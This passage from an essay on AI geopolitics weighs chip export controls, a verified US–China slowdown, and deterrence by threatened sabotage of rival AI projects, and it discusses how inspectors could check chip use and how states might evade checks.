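Amodei wants the United States to keep advanced chips from China to extend the American lead. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he argued that denying authoritarian countries chips and chipmaking machines for a few years would give democracies a buffer they could use to build AI more carefully.

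The controls seem to restrict China. The best American AI chip it can buy, with a licence, is Nvidia's H200, which Bessent called second-tier. The November rules also cover overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent said China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own chips, which he thought were probably many years behind. Chinese commentators reply that more restrictions will only make China self-sufficient sooner. Both views could be right, since controls can slow China for several years but make it harder to restrict afterwards.

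The plan's weakest premise is that America would use the extra lead for safety. Aschenbrenner argued similarly in 2024 that the United States needed a healthy lead it could "cash in" for more work on alignment. Rendall and colleagues answer that the Trump administration wants to dominate AI and has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned. Unless a law slows American companies, export controls lengthen their lead without requiring them to use it for safety. Controls could also provoke the race that Rendall and colleagues want to avoid.

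### Slowing down together

The AI Futures Project prefers an international slowdown, which it described in *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026). The United States and China would each limit how fast AI advances and check the other's compliance. The group thinks this could gain years and perhaps decades, but it expects American restraint alone to gain about a year at most.

Under Plan A, developers would publish all their AI research. A company would have less reason to look for better training methods, because it would have to share any it found. Publication would also make cheating easier to spot and let more people work on safety. The United States would give up more secrets than China, but it would lose less by doing so if Chinese companies were going to steal them anyway.

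Plan A assumed that the United States and China would reach an agreement before the United States seriously regulated its own companies. The AI Futures Project now thinks it may be better for the United States to regulate its companies first, partly because China might follow. Chinese leaders have their own reasons to fear losing control of AI, and American limits would weaken the argument that China has to hurry. If China did not follow, American auditors would at least have practised methods that a later agreement could use.

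The plan depends most on both governments accepting close inspection. Rendall and colleagues doubt that an agreement could be verified, and that states would tolerate the necessary monitoring if it could. Someone would also have to punish cheats. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the penalties might have to be severe and apply even to quite small violations, because a cheat could gain so much. They suggest starting with economic sanctions but find few concrete proposals for anything stronger. Sanctions might not deter a government that expected to dominate the world within a year.

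### Threatening to disable a rival's project

A country could also try to hold its rival back without an agreement. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed "mutually assured AI malfunction", named after the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction. Each power would warn the others that it would disable any attempt to build superintelligence. It would start with covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run, and then move to open cyberattacks, with missile strikes on data centres as a last resort. If every government expected this response, none would try to build superintelligence.

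This would answer the objection to caution, because a country that slowed down could still stop one that didn't. The weakest premise is that each government would believe the other's threat. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they find it hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over an apparently harmless data centre. They think an attack would be much more likely once a rival's AI was visibly and rapidly improving itself. The threat would therefore be least convincing early on, when it could prevent a project from starting, and by the time it became convincing the two countries might be close to war.

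Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that the arrangement could become more dangerous as cybersecurity improves. If AI could find and repair weaknesses in a data centre's defences, sabotage and hacking might stop working, leaving only missile strikes. A government might then bomb a data centre because it wrongly believed its rival was training a forbidden model there. The threat would also weaken over time, since better algorithms would eventually let developers do without large data centres that could be attacked.

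They still think deterrence deserves study, because an unrestrained race could also lead to nuclear war. Deterrence looks much worse than an agreement as a permanent solution, but it might be useful as a threat to back one up, giving a country that suspected cheating an alternative to racing.

Rendall and colleagues recommend giving safety research away, an easier step that needs no treaty or threat. No country benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. For much the same reason, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union during the Cold War about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing safety research wouldn't slow anybody down, and some of it also makes models more capable, so a country would have to choose what to share. But it would reduce the danger even if the less careful side won.

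### What inspectors would have to check

An agreement to slow down is only as good as each side's knowledge of the other's chips and what they are doing.

| What inspectors need to know | How they could find out | How a country could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| How many AI chips it has | Factory and sales records, serial numbers, counts on site | Smuggle chips, or make them secretly at home |
| Where its data centres are | Satellite images, electricity use, waste heat, informants | Use many small sites, or hide chips in ordinary buildings |
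| Whether the chips are training models or serving customers | Devices that measure the traffic between chips | Use training methods that need little traffic |
| What research the chips are doing | Records that inspectors partly rerun, auditors on site | Falsify the records, or label the work as something else |

The AI Futures Project calls chips outside the agreement "dark compute". Inspectors could find most of them through factory records if they tracked every chip from the start, but many chips are already in use, and smugglers have moved some of those. Governments can limit the problem by improving their records now, before an agreement is in place.

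Measuring traffic between a data centre's chips is promising because training a model and serving customers produce different patterns of traffic. To train a large model, thousands of chips must exchange enormous amounts of data almost continuously. A small group of chips can answer a customer's question without sending much data outside the group. Inspectors could therefore attach monitors called network taps to the cables, or physically limit the connections between groups. The AI Futures Project calls the second approach inference-only retrofitting, where inference means running a finished model. Customers' questions could stay private.

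But training is harder to distinguish from serving customers than it used to be. In reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time attempting tasks, much as it does when serving customers, and exchanges updates only occasionally. Limits on traffic would therefore hinder this later stage of training far less than the first.

Inspectors need trustworthy records to find out what the chips are working on. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips regularly save a snapshot of the model they are training. Inspectors could then rerun short stretches of the training and check whether the results matched the developer's account. Chips can also contain a sealed area that signs a statement of which program ran. A zero-knowledge proof goes further by showing mathematically that a computation followed the rules, without revealing the computation itself. However, producing one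 for a large model takes a great deal of extra computing.

The AI Futures Project thinks software-based methods should be good enough for American companies, which are unlikely to tamper with chips in their own data centres. But a government might well tamper with its chips, so an agreement with China would need tougher hardware, which engineers would have to develop relatively quickly.

### Why a slowdown can be harder to check than a stop

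If an agreement bans all training of stronger models, one confirmed training run proves that somebody has cheated. A slowdown allows some training, so inspectors have to work out how much is taking place.

Suppose inspectors can examine randomly chosen hours of chip use and always recognise research when they see it. Under a complete stop, a country secretly spends 3% of its chip time on research. About 100 samples would give inspectors a 95% chance of catching it at least once:

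1 − 0.97^100 ≈ 95%

Now suppose the agreement allows 15% and the country uses 18%. The cheating is the same size, but finding research in a sample no longer proves a violation. Inspectors have to tell 18% from 15%, and random variation could easily hide the difference. They would need about 1,650 samples to have a 95% chance of catching the country and only a 5% chance of accusing an honest one. The two governments would also argue about what counted as research.

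A slowdown also leaves research teams and frontier training runs in place, so a cheater can hide extra work among them. Inspectors have to look more closely at the permitted research and may learn valuable secrets from it. A full pause lets them rely more on simple physical measures, such as disconnecting cables or switching chips off. And if the permitted research finds better algorithms, hidden chips become more useful.

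The comparison reverses for chips that inspectors never find. A small secret project would probably stay behind large legal ones during a slowdown, but under a stop it would be the only project making progress. By the estimate given earlier, a tenfold cut in research compute slows progress about sixfold, so a country that hid a tenth of its research compute could make a year's normal progress in about six years. A stop of a year or two could survive that, but one that lasted for decades would need inspectors who could find almost every chip.

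Preparation would make either kind of agreement easier. The AI Futures Project thinks that if the United States and China decided to stop tomorrow, each might have to switch off most of its AI chips, because neither could show the other what its chips were doing. With monitoring equipment already in place, they could keep the chips running and go on serving customers.
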